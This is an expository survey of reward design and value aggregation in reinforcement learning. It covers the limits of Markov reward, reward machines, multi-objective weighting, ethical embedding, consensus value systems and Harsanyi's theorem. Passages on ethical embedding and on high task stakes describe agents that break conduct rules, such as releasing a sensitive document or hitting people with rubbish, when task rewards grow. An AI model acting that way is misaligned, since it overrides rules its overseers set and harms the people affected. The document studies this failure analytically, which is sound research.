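Suppose a machine visits two households in turn and brings each either bread or milk. The households share their food, so the machine should bring bread to one and milk to the other, and it makes no difference which gets which. It visits both equally often whatever it brings. Write F(bread) for the total discounted reward it collects at the first house if it always brings bread there, S(milk) for the total at the second house if it always brings milk there, and so on. Returns add up over states, so the four policies score as follows:

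| First house | Second house | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | Milk | Yes | F(bread) + S(milk) |
| Milk | Bread | Yes | F(milk) + S(bread) |
| Bread | Bread | No | F(bread) + S(bread) |
| Milk | Milk | No | F(milk) + S(milk) |

The two acceptable policies have the same combined score as the two unacceptable ones, F(bread) + F(milk) + S(bread) + S(milk). If both acceptable policies scored above both unacceptable ones, their combined score would be higher, so no reward can rank the policies this way. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the transitions does not help.

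A clerk might be allowed to be strict or lenient, as long as both applicants are treated the same. The same sums, with the roles swapped, show that no reward based only on the applicant at the desk can express this form of equal treatment.

Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom. Under that axiom, adding the same first step before two options multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which can weaken or erase the preference but cannot reverse it. The milk and bread example breaks the axiom because milk at the second house is better than bread if the first house gave bread, but worse if the first house gave milk.

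Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the machine never reaches. Bowling and colleagues set it aside because the two policies produce identical histories. That seems fair unless the designer cares what the machine would have done in that state.

### Finding the reward when there is one

Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It relies on the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the pair's occupancy times its reward. Every constraint on returns is therefore linear in the unknown rewards, so the problem can be solved with linear programming, a standard method.

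The program first lists the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then requires all acceptable policies to have equal value and to exceed the value of each fringe policy by at least ε, and makes ε as large as possible. Checking the fringe is enough because any policy that isn't optimal can be improved one state at a time, and a path of improvements into the acceptable set has to pass through a fringe policy. In the bread and milk case, the largest possible ε is 0, so the program reports failure.

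The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but the problem becomes NP-hard (in practice, infeasible for large cases) if the reward can take only finitely many values. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* suggests using the algorithm to test whether the state description is good enough for the task.

To see how common failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point, usually in environments with four states, three actions and γ = 0.95. In nearly all settings, no Markov reward could express some of the sets. The share of sets that could be expressed fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike. A suitable reward existed more often under the looser criterion, which lets acceptable policies differ in return. Failures therefore occur outside contrived cases, though a random set of policies may not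 closely resemble anything a person would want.

The other experiment used a 4 × 3 grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slips sideways with probability 0.35. Two very cautious policies were acceptable. In both, when the agent is next to the fire, it moves at right angles to the direction it needs and waits for a slip to carry it forward. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, the learner quickly reached one of these policies when given a reward from the algorithm. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it ended slightly short of a perfect match because that reward makes somewhat different behaviour optimal. The designed reward had an advantage, since Alice had to know the right policies before she could compute it.

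A reward can also stop working when the environment changes. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with the same states and actions, in which staying put and switching places require opposite actions. One task is expressible in each separately, but no single reward on states expresses it in both. (In this case, a reward on pairs of states and actions would solve the problem.)

### Adding memory to the state

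The usual fix is to include the relevant part of the past in the state. If the state includes the machine's last delivery, the designer can reward the machine for bringing something different, and the bread and milk task becomes easy. The two original states become five, one for each combination of house and last delivery, plus the start.

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove made this repair systematic in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996). Their example is a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody has asked for it. The designer writes the condition as a formula in a temporal logic, a language for statements about what has happened and when. An algorithm works backwards from the formula to find what history each state must record, then builds an ordinary MDP with these enlarged states. They proved that an optimal policy for the new MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

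The amount of memory needed depends on the condition. Recording whether anybody has ever asked for coffee takes one bit. If the reward requires coffee now and a request exactly two steps ago, four states become twelve. For a request exactly n steps ago, the machine may need to record which of the last n steps included a request, which gives 2ⁿ possible records, more than a million for n = 20. Recording complete histories is always sufficient, but their number grows exponentially with the length of the task. Somebody also has to know in advance which facts to record.

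A more recent tool for the same purpose is the reward machine, which uses a few internal states to track progress and assign rewards accordingly. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes one for a mining task that gives a reward of 1 for bringing gold to market and 1.1 for platinum, provided the agent did everything in the right order. Ordinary reward machines give fixed rewards, so the paper extends them to rewards that vary by chance.

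Defenders of scalar reward have a strong case if the state can include memory. Any preference among histories that satisfies the first four axioms can be written as a sum of rewards once the state contains enough of the past. This includes preferences about promises, turn-taking and equal treatment. On this view, the problems Abel and colleagues found come from poor descriptions of the state, not from reward itself. Sometimes the system already has the necessary memory. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a score for a whole response splits into rewards for its successive pieces if each state records the text so far, which a language model reads anyway.

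The defence weakens the hypothesis. If the state may hold the whole history, the hypothesis adds little to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a machine with limited memory may be unable to compute the reward. Combining the goals of several people can also require memory.

### Goals that memory does not rescue

Adding memory to a reward function doesn't help when a goal violates one of the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints on expected totals can do so. Suppose a taxi firm wants to earn as much as possible while keeping the daily risk of a collision at or below 1%. Plan A earns 100 with a risk of 0.5%, and plan B earns 200 with a risk of 2%. Only A meets the limit, so the firm prefers A. Now suppose the firm tosses a coin each day, follows the plan on heads and parks the cars on tails. Under plan A, it expects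 to earn 50 at a risk of 0.25%. Under plan B, it expects to earn 100 at a risk of 1%, which is within the limit, so it prefers B. This change in preference violates the independence axiom, so no reward function, with or without memory, can rank the options this way.

It is unclear whether this is a fault in the reward or in the goal. If plan B is too dangerous to choose outright, it is hard to see why choosing it by coin toss should be acceptable. But a regulator who caps the average number of accidents across a large fleet may care about that average.

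A reward function can express some attitudes to risk but not others. Suppose a machine receives 0 or 1 with equal chance, then chooses between a further 0 and 1, and its objective is the mean total minus three times the variance. Always taking the 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first payment always gives a total of 1, for a score of 1, so the best policy depends on the past. Bowling and colleagues handle this by enlarging the state, which makes the compensating policy optimal. Enlarging the state still cannot reproduce the full ranking, because penalising variance also violates independence. The objective ranks a sure 2 above a sure 1, yet it ranks a coin toss between 1 and 0 above a coin toss between 2 and 0, which few people would defend. A more sensible form of caution, such as maximising the expected square root of the total,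 satisfies all four axioms and needs only a running total in the state.

People's preferences can violate the other axioms too. Giving one value strict priority over another violates continuity. Somebody who cannot compare justice with mercy violates completeness, though it is less clear in this case that the fault lies with the person rather than the axiom. Psychologists have also found that people's choices regularly break the axioms. Bowling and colleagues answer that having a goal is different from how one behaves in pursuing it. This is true, but it doesn't much help anyone who wants to infer the goal from the behaviour.

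In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions under which scalar Markov rewards can express these three kinds of task, and find that such rewards cannot express most tasks of each kind. Modal tasks concern what the machine could do as well as what it does. For example, a modal task might require that the machine always be able to return to where it started.

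### Richer ways to state an objective

A designer can also give up step-by-step rewards and score something larger than a single step. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. The table gives five of the 17, with examples that follow from the paper's results.

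| What receives a score | A goal it can express | A goal it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Each step | Drive slowly | Bring the two houses different things |
| Each step, with limited memory (reward machine) | Bring the two houses different things | Arrive eventually, no matter when |
| The whole trajectory | Arrive eventually, no matter when | Succeed with probability 0.5 or more, with no credit for exceeding it |
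| The occupancy measure | Succeed with probability 0.5 or more, with no credit for exceeding it | Differ only in states the machine never reaches |
| The policy itself | Differ only in states the machine never reaches | Some strict priorities |

An average score over trajectories can't express the 0.5 threshold because, if success raises the average at all, more success raises it further. A function of the occupancy measure can level off. Subramani and colleagues prove that such functions are exactly as expressive as functions of several expected returns, but matching one with expected returns may take a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which would be 18 rewards even for the three-state car.

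Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive objectives in their ordering is tractable in general, so a more expressive objective is not necessarily better. None of the more practical objectives is best overall. For example, a linear temporal logic formula is either true or false of each trajectory, so in a deterministic environment it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order. A long-run average reward can do that, but it is unaffected by anything that happens only at the beginning, such as one early accident. The comparison covers only constant discount factors and policies that don't depend on history, and some of the equivalences depend on very artificial functions.

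### Reward as a language

In *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), Abel and Ho propose organising these results by treating rewards as the syntax of a goal and preferences among policies as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way, much as an active and a passive sentence can describe the same event.

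Some changes to a reward function preserve the best behaviour. Suppose a runner training for a marathon gets a bonus for each improvement on the previous day's time. The runner can collect bonuses forever by slowing down and speeding up again. If slowing down brings a penalty equal to the bonus for the same improvement, the gains and losses cancel over each cycle, and the original goal still determines the best policy.

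Languages for goals differ in how easily a machine can compute with them, as well as in what they can express. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow. Abel and Ho list average-reward, risk-sensitive and constrained objectives as more expressive than Markov rewards and still suited to dynamic programming, so a more expressive language is not always much harder to compute with. They leave open which axioms goals should satisfy, and whether to start from the reward or from the preference. Their informal summary of the 2021 theorem is too strong, because it implies that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. In an environment with one state and two actions, a Markov reward can express every such set.

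Defining goals in terms of preferences also does not answer the objection of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, because preferences omit the reasons behind them. Under this definition, the two passengers who want the car to drive slowly for different reasons have the same goal.

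## How are several values combined, and does the order matter?

A model can keep a person's values apart by giving the machine a separate reward for each one. A step of a car trip might earn 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for speed. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) call this model a multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*. It has states, actions and transition probabilities, like an ordinary MDP, but its reward is a vector with one number for each value.

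The entries add up separately over time, so a policy's expected return is also a vector. Unlike ordinary returns, vectors can't always be ranked, because one policy may be safer and another faster. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one value without doing worse on another, and there are usually many such policies.

To choose among them, a modeller can turn the vector into one number, which is called scalarisation. The most common method is a weighted sum,

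w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …,

where V₁ is the expected return for the first value and w₁ is its weight. A weighted sum of returns equals the return from a weighted sum of rewards. The modeller can therefore merge the rewards at every step and solve an ordinary MDP with standard methods.

Roijers and colleagues describe situations in which it is still useful to keep the rewards separate. A transport planner may care about delays and pollution, and the price of pollution credits may change daily, so it is easier to compute in advance a set of plans that contains the best one for every price. In other cases, nobody can say how much weight each reward should get. A committee may be unable to say how many minutes of travel time a beautiful view is worth, but can easily choose between two actual railway plans.

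### What a weighted sum cannot select

Suppose a machine can choose among three policies. Policy A scores (1, 0) on two values, B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.45, 0.45). All three are Pareto-optimal. If the first value has weight w and the second 1 − w, the weighted totals are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.45 for C. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no choice of weights selects C, the balanced policy.

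This matters less if the machine may randomise. A coin toss between A and B, made once at the start, scores (0.5, 0.5) on average, which is better than C on both values. *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) gives the general result that, once policies can be random, the Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that are best for some weighted sum. Still, no choice of weights singles out the coin toss, because it is best only under equal weights, and then A and B tie with it.

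The average also doesn't show what happens in each run. The coin toss gives everything to one value on heads and everything to the other on tails, while C, if it scores 0.45 on both every time, is balanced in every run. Which is better depends on whether the person's utility applies to the average scores or to the scores in each run. If the utility is the lower of the two scores, applying it to the averages gives 0.5 for the coin toss and 0.45 for C, so the coin toss is better. Applying it to each run gives 0 for every coin toss and 0.45 for C, so C is better.

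Researchers call the first criterion scalarised expected returns and the second expected scalarised returns. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) illustrate the first with a company that processes thousands of videos and cares about average speed and power use, and the second with a patient who undergoes a treatment once and cares about that one outcome. They add a third criterion, which applies the utility at every step and sums the results. Suppose one policy earns (1, 0) and then (0, 1), while another earns (0.3, 0.3) twice. The first policy can have the higher utility when judged by the whole run (1 against 0.6) but the lower utility when judged step by step (0 against 0.6). All three criteria agree if the utility is a weighted sum, and can disagree otherwise.

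Mertens and colleagues argue that one problem may need several of these criteria at once. In their example, a scheduler assigns three workers to three tasks with toxic materials every day for 30 days. Apart from some random variation, a worker's daily dose is the toxicity of the task multiplied by one minus the worker's skill. Harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day and around 400 in a month. The most skilled worker (skill 0.75) gets a dose of 17.5 a day from the most toxic task (toxicity 70), which is safe each day but adds up to 525 over the month. To bring that total below 400, a colleague has to take over for at least nine days, at a dose of 28 or 56 a day, both above the daily level of 25. A criterion applied only to days or only to months would miss one of these harms, and each existing method handles only one timescale.

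Utilities that are not weighted sums are also harder to compute with. Standard algorithms split a return into the present reward and the value of what follows. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) points out that this split fails when the utility applies to the whole run, because the worth of the next reward then depends on what the machine has already collected. For example, to balance the totals, the machine must track which value is behind. As with promises and turn-taking, the solution is to add information to the state, in this case the running totals, but this makes the problem larger.

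### Priorities and constraints

Some people would refuse to trade one value for another at any exchange rate. A strict order of priority, also called a lexicographic order, compares policies on the most important value and uses the next one only to break ties. If the first value has priority, the machine picks A, and would still pick A if B scored a million on the second value. The lower value has very little influence because exact ties are rare when returns depend on many small probabilities.

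A less extreme method is a constraint, where the modeller sets a minimum for one value and maximises the other. If the first value must reach 0.4 and the machine cannot randomise, it picks C, which no weighted sum could select. If it can randomise, it does better by choosing A with probability 0.4 and B otherwise, for an average of (0.4, 0.6). Roijers and colleagues note that a constraint also sets a priority, because any policy that meets it ranks above any policy that fails it. But once a policy meets the minimum, further improvement in that value counts for nothing. A constraint suits a duty not to injure people better than it suits generosity, where more is better.

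### Choosing a large enough weight

Strict priority and weighted sums are generally incompatible. In a finite MDP, however, a weighted sum can reproduce the choice that strict priority would make if the weight on the higher-priority value is large enough. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) base their ethical embedding method on this fact in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*.

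They define a moral value as a set of norms together with a score for how praiseworthy each action is. The score is there because some good actions, such as acts of charity, go beyond duty, and a list of obligations and prohibitions would leave them out. Breaking a norm earns an ethical reward of −1, and a praiseworthy action earns up to 1. A policy is ethical if it never breaks a norm and also collects as much praise as any policy can. It is ethically optimal if, among the ethical policies, it does best at the machine's own task. The aim is to find a weight w such that every policy that maximises

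task return + w × ethical return

is ethically optimal.

Suppose the ethically optimal policy has an ethical return of 10 and a task return of 2, and an alternative has 8 and 6. If the ethical return is multiplied by a weight w, the ethical policy scores higher when 10w + 2 > 8w + 6, that is, when w > 2. This threshold is the alternative's advantage on the task, 4, divided by its ethical shortfall, 2. Each alternative has such a threshold, and a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a highest threshold. With any weight above it, the ethical policy scores higher than every alternative. The proof assumes that at least one policy is perfect on both counts, so it does not cover a machine that has to break one norm to keep another.

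Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a small game. Two agents walk to work, and the one on the left finds rubbish in its way. It can throw the rubbish aside, which may hit the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Reaching the destination earns 20, and every other step earns −1. The ethical reward is −1 for hitting the other agent and 1 for using the bin. Each of three policies is best for some range of weights.

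| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Never throw it at the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Always take it to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

Discounting makes the ethical returns small. With γ = 0.7, a reward of 1 that is four steps away counts for only 0.24. The threshold of 7 comes from comparing the two more ethical policies: (1.43 − 0.59) ÷ (0.24 − 0.12) = 7. With a weight of 7.1, a standard learning algorithm settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

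The result was expected, since the theorem guarantees it and the game is tiny. Finding the weight is harder. The method first computes every policy that is best for some choice of weights, so the designer has already found the ethical policy before the machine starts to learn it. The designed rewards of Abel and colleagues had the same drawback.

The weight needed also depends on the task rewards. If every task reward in the game becomes ten times larger, the threshold rises from 7 to 70. With the old weight of 7.1, throwing the rubbish aside regardless now scores about 43 and using the bin about 8, so the machine goes back to hitting people with rubbish.

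### When the stakes rise

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, a paper from November 2026, analyse this weakness for an agent that meets many situations with the same fixed weights. In each situation it chooses between completing its task and observing a rule of conduct. The task stakes u_T measure how much completing the task is worth, and the conduct stakes u_C how much the rule matters. An assistant may receive a request to share a document, for example. Urgency raises the task stakes, and the sensitivity of the contents raises the conduct stakes. The agent completes the task with probability

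1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_T u_T − θ_C u_C)),

where θ_T and θ_C are its two weights. The choice is random, but it favours whichever side has the higher weighted stakes.

Brennan and colleagues prove that if θ_T is positive, the probability of breaking the rule rises with the stakes of the task and approaches 1, however much the rule matters. If a request is urgent enough, the agent will almost certainly release the document, even if people would never approve. The designer can prevent this by setting θ_T to zero, but then the agent's probability of completing a task never exceeds one half, even where people nearly always want it to complete the task.

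One numerical example uses an environment of 144 situations. In 60 of these, where the conduct stakes are 2 or more, people never reward completing the task. The best compromise across all 144 gives the task a weight of 2.18 and conduct a weight of 2.98. At conduct stakes of 2.5, an agent with these weights breaks the rule about 0.5% of the time when the task stakes are 1, 29% when they are 3, and 99.6% when they are 6. The weights have to be moderate because they also apply to the other 84 situations, where people do accept a trade-off.

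This does not contradict the theorem on ethical embedding, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues fix the environment first and then choose a weight for it, while Brennan and colleagues fix the weights and let the stakes grow. A designer can choose a safe weight only if they know the largest possible task reward, and that weight may make the machine too timid elsewhere. A hard prohibition holds at any stakes, and Brennan and colleagues find that it can be worth having when a single violation could end a deployment. However, experience cannot correct a mistaken prohibition. Brennan and colleagues also study an agent that learns how often people reward each action in each situation. Its decision rule does not depend on the task stakes, so raising them cannot make it commit a violation, but its conduct is only as good as the rewards people give.

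Weighted sums are therefore best justified when a person would trade the values against each other and the modeller knows the range of the rewards.

### Several people with several values

When a group of people holds several values, the modeller must decide whether to combine preferences across people or across values first. Sierra and colleagues define two functions for each order. In one order, the first function merges each person's preferences across values into an overall preference, and the second merges these overall preferences across people. In the other, the first function merges everyone's preferences about each value, and the second merges the results across values. Both orders produce a single number for the group's preference between two states.

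Suppose α and β judge a proposed change. On the scale from −1 to 1, α gives it 0.6 for security and −0.2 for privacy, and β gives it −0.4 for security and 0.8 for privacy.

| | Security | Privacy | Mean of the two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| β | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mean of the two people | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Both routes give 0.2. With plain means the two results always match, because each route adds the same four numbers and divides by four. Taking the lowest score at both stages also gives matching results, here −0.4.

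The two routes can give different results when the two stages use different formulas. Suppose the group judges a change by the value it serves worst, but takes the mean over people. If we combine values first, α's worst score is −0.2 and β's is −0.4, so the mean is −0.3 and the group rejects the change. If we average over people first, the means are 0.1 for security and 0.3 for privacy, so the lower is 0.1 and the group accepts the change.

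The mean of people's worst scores can never exceed the worst of the mean scores, because a person's worst score is never higher than their score for any particular value. The same arithmetic applies to the coin toss between A and B, with runs in place of people. Averaging first hides how lopsided each run is, just as it hides each person's serious loss here. Neither order is a mistake. Combining values first protects each person from a loss on any value, while combining people first protects the community's overall level of each value and lets α's gain in security make up for β's loss.

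Different personal weights cause another kind of disagreement, even if every step is an average. Suppose α gives security a weight of 0.9 and privacy 0.1, and β does the reverse. Then α's overall score is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (−0.2) = 0.52 and β's is 0.1 × (−0.4) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.68, for a mean of 0.60. If we average the scores and the weights first, the scores are 0.1 and 0.3, the weights are 0.5 each, and the result is 0.20. This result is 0.40 lower because each person gives more weight to the value they think the change would serve, and averaging scores and weights separately loses that connection.

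This loss can lead a group to adopt a change that every member rejects. If the weights are swapped, so that α cares mostly about privacy and β mostly about security, α's overall score is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.12 and β's is 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.28. Both oppose the change. But the averaged scores and weights are the same as before, so the result is still 0.20 and the group adopts the change.

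That is a strong reason to combine each person's values first when weights differ. (Harsanyi's theorem, the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities, also concerns each person's overall utility.) The problem disappears if everyone has the same weights, or if everyone gives the same scores and differs only in weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* takes the second approach, assuming that people in a society nearly agree on how far each behaviour serves each value, while groups differ in how much importance they give each value. This assumption may come close to holding in medicine, but it does not hold for α and β.

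### One value system for a whole society

Besides a verdict on one change, a group may want a shared value system to apply to later decisions. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, describe a method for computing such a system, and *Finding our common moral values* (2025) counted it as the only method so far. In their model, a person's value system has two parts. The first is a table of scores from −1 to 1 for how praiseworthy the person judges it to be to perform, or not perform, each action with respect to each value. The second is a set of scores from 0 to 1 for how strongly the person prefers each value to each other value.

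The method looks for the consensus that is closest to everybody's value system. For a single entry in the tables, it chooses the number x that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − x|ᵖ,

where xᵢ is the entry of person i and wᵢ is that person's influence. For a whole table, it adds up these terms over all the entries. This is known as ℓp-regression, and the exponent p determines how much large disagreements count.

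With p = 1, only the total disagreement matters, and the best x is the median. With p = 2, the best x is the weighted mean. As p grows, the largest disagreement dominates, and in the limit p = ∞ the method minimises the distance to the person furthest away. For a single entry, this puts x halfway between the two extremes. Lera-Leri and colleagues call the p = 1 solution utilitarian and the p = ∞ solution egalitarian.

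Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to 34 countries with data from the European Values Study, treating each country as one member of the group. The two values were religiosity and permissiveness, and the two actions were divorce and adoption by homosexual couples. A country's preference for religiosity was the share of its respondents who called religion important. They used the views of religious respondents as the judgements under religiosity and the views of the others as the judgements under permissiveness. The survey did not ask about refraining from either action, so they reversed the sign of the judgements about performing it.

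| Consensus | p = 1, equal influence | p = 1, influence by population | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for religiosity | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.580 |
| Adoption, judged under religiosity | −0.288 | 0.007 | −0.158 |
| Divorce, judged under religiosity | 0.013 | 0.123 | 0.029 |
| Adoption, judged under permissiveness | −0.054 | 0.187 | −0.077 |
| Divorce, judged under permissiveness | 0.318 | 0.503 | 0.234 |

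At p = ∞, the figure of 0.580 is the midpoint between Czechia, at 0.22, and Georgia, at 0.94. Changes in the other 32 countries don't affect it unless one of them becomes more extreme than these two. Population has no effect either, so Iceland counts as much as Russia. At p = 1, population matters a great deal. Germany, France and Britain lean permissive, and weighting by population gives them enough influence to turn a slightly religious consensus into a permissive one that narrowly accepts adoption.

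Some of these numbers are not uniquely determined. With 34 equally influential countries, any number between the 17th and 18th values, Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51, is a median. The table reports 0.504, but at p = 1 the data do not determine whether religiosity or permissiveness comes first. At p = ∞, the method minimises only the largest disagreement in each table. For the judgements, the largest disagreement is over adoption under permissiveness, where Azerbaijan has −0.85 and Iceland 0.70. The consensus values for the other judgements can vary within limits without increasing that disagreement. For divorce under permissiveness, any value from about −0.01 to 0.32 would be as good as the reported 0.234. This egalitarian consensus therefore does not protect people whose disagreement is large but not the largest.

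The same p can also affect the two parts of a value system, judgements and preferences, differently. With influence by population, p = 2.5 gives a consensus closer to the egalitarian solution for judgements, but closer to the utilitarian one for preferences. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore suggest plotting both before choosing p. They present the study as an illustration of the method, not as a finding about Europe.

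More fundamentally, the method merges judgements and preferences separately, so it combines people before it combines values. If α and β use it with p = 2, it averages their scores and their weights, which is the same calculation that led to approval of a change they both opposed. Anyone who scores decisions with the resulting value system can run into this problem, regardless of the country data.

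Another objection is that a single consensus may represent nobody. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single consensus with several agreements. Each person states a value system and how far from it they are willing to move. A program links people whose systems lie within each other's limits. It then moves each person's position a little towards the positions of the people they are linked to, while their original view pulls it back. Links form when positions come close and break when they drift too far apart. The population eventually splits into groups, each with its own agreement.

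On the European data, a moderate limit produced two groups, one mainly of Eastern European countries together with Italy and Portugal, and the other mainly of Western European countries. For adoption judged under religiosity, the two groups' agreements are −0.62 and 0.11. The egalitarian consensus of −0.158 is far from both.

The other test used a 2020 consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân, with value systems for 876 participants. The widest limit put everyone in one group, and the narrowest produced 45 groups, many containing a single person. With eight groups, the option of becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands came first in one group and last in another.

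Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that people are much closer to their own group's consensus than to a single consensus for everyone. This is partly because smaller groups are easier to satisfy. The groups are more useful for showing how people disagree, and they could guide decisions that can differ between districts. If the municipality needs one energy policy for everyone, it still has to choose between the groups.

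## When can different people's rewards be added up?

Adding or averaging people's rewards treats 0.6 for one person as equal to 0.6 for another. Suppose a machine can follow one of two policies. Policy A gives Ana a return of 1 and Ben 0, while policy B gives Ana 0 and Ben 0.6. The totals are 1 and 0.6, so the machine chooses A. Doubling all of Ben's rewards doesn't change his preferences, even among gambles, but it raises the total for B to 1.2, so the machine switches to B.

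The two car routes had the same problem with units of time, but there the traveller's own choices could show how much sustainability they would give up for more efficiency. Ana's and Ben's choices for themselves don't show how large a gain for Ana would make up for a loss to Ben.

### Rankings without numbers

One response is to discard the numbers and keep only each person's ranking, but a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits this approach. Suppose Ana ranks three policies A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and a third person, Cara, ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions Arrow set for any rule that combines rankings. The rule must produce a ranking whatever the individual rankings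 are, follow any unanimous preference, prevent any one person from dictating every result, and rank two options based only on how people rank those two. With three or more options and at least two people, no rule meets all of these conditions.

Voting rules, covered in the next section, give up at least one condition. Another option is to use comparisons of welfare between people as well as each person's ranking. Arrow deliberately excluded these comparisons because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen argued that a planner who wants to rank social outcomes may need them.

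### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi showed how much follows if people rank gambles as well as outcomes. His theorem has the following premises:

- Each person's preferences among gambles satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. This condition is called Pareto indifference.
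- Everybody, including whoever decides for the group, uses the same probabilities.

The conclusion is that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

V(group) = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof for two people that needs little more than coin tosses. Let Ana's and Ben's utilities each run from 0 to 1, and let G(a, b) be the group's utility when Ana has a and Ben has b, with G(0, 0) = 0. Compare two gambles. The first gives (a, b) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. The second gives (a, 0) on heads and (0, b) on tails. Either way, Ana has an even chance of a and Ben has an even chance of b, so both are indifferent. The group must then be indifferent as well, and since it ranks gambles by expected utility,

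½G(a, b) + ½G(0, 0) = ½G(a, 0) + ½G(0, b), so G(a, b) = G(a, 0) + G(0, b).

The other step uses the meaning of Ana's scale. A utility of 0.7 means that she is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst. If Ben gets 0 throughout, he is indifferent too, so G(0.7, 0) = 0.7 × G(1, 0). The same reasoning applies to any other value of a, and to Ben's scale. If we write w₁ for G(1, 0) and w₂ for G(0, 1), then G(a, b) = w₁a + w₂b.

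The proof assumes that every combination of Ana's and Ben's outcomes is possible. Without that assumption, the group's utility is still a weighted sum, but more than one set of weights may fit.

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) restates the theorem for policies in an MDP, with expected returns as the utilities. The same weights then apply in every state and to every policy, so a machine that satisfies the premises cannot give Ana more weight in one situation and Ben more in another. Pitis also explains why everyone must share the same probabilities. If Ana thinks the coin is biased, she need not be indifferent between the two gambles, and the first step of the proof fails. A designer can avoid this by evaluating everyone's rewards with the machine's own probabilities, but this overrides what people believe. A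 later section covers groups whose beliefs or discount factors differ.

### Are the premises acceptable?

An egalitarian will object to the proof's first step. When a = b = 1, the first gamble gives both people everything or both nothing, while the second always gives one person everything and the other nothing. Anyone who thinks equality matters in itself will prefer the first gamble, but Pareto indifference forbids that preference. Greaves mentions this in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* as a principled reason to reject the Pareto premise for gambles. A person can do so and still accept the premise for outcomes that are certain.

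In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to applying the independence axiom to the group's preferences. Suppose Ana and Ben both need the only available kidney and have equally strong claims. A hospital may be indifferent between giving it to Ana and giving it to Ben, yet prefer tossing a coin to either. Independence rules this out, because a coin toss between two equally good results can be no better than either result. A defender of the axiom can reply that fair treatment is part of the result, so "Ana gets the kidney after a coin toss" is a better outcome than "Ana gets the kidney because the doctor picked her". As with promises and turn-taking, the state then has to include how the decision was made.

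### Where do the weights come from?

The theorem doesn't solve the scale problem. If we double Ben's utilities, we can keep the group's ranking the same by halving his weight, but the theorem doesn't determine his original weight. In the opening example, the group chooses B if 0.6 × w₂ > w₁, that is, if Ben's weight is more than 5/3 of Ana's. The theorem's premises are compatible with either choice.

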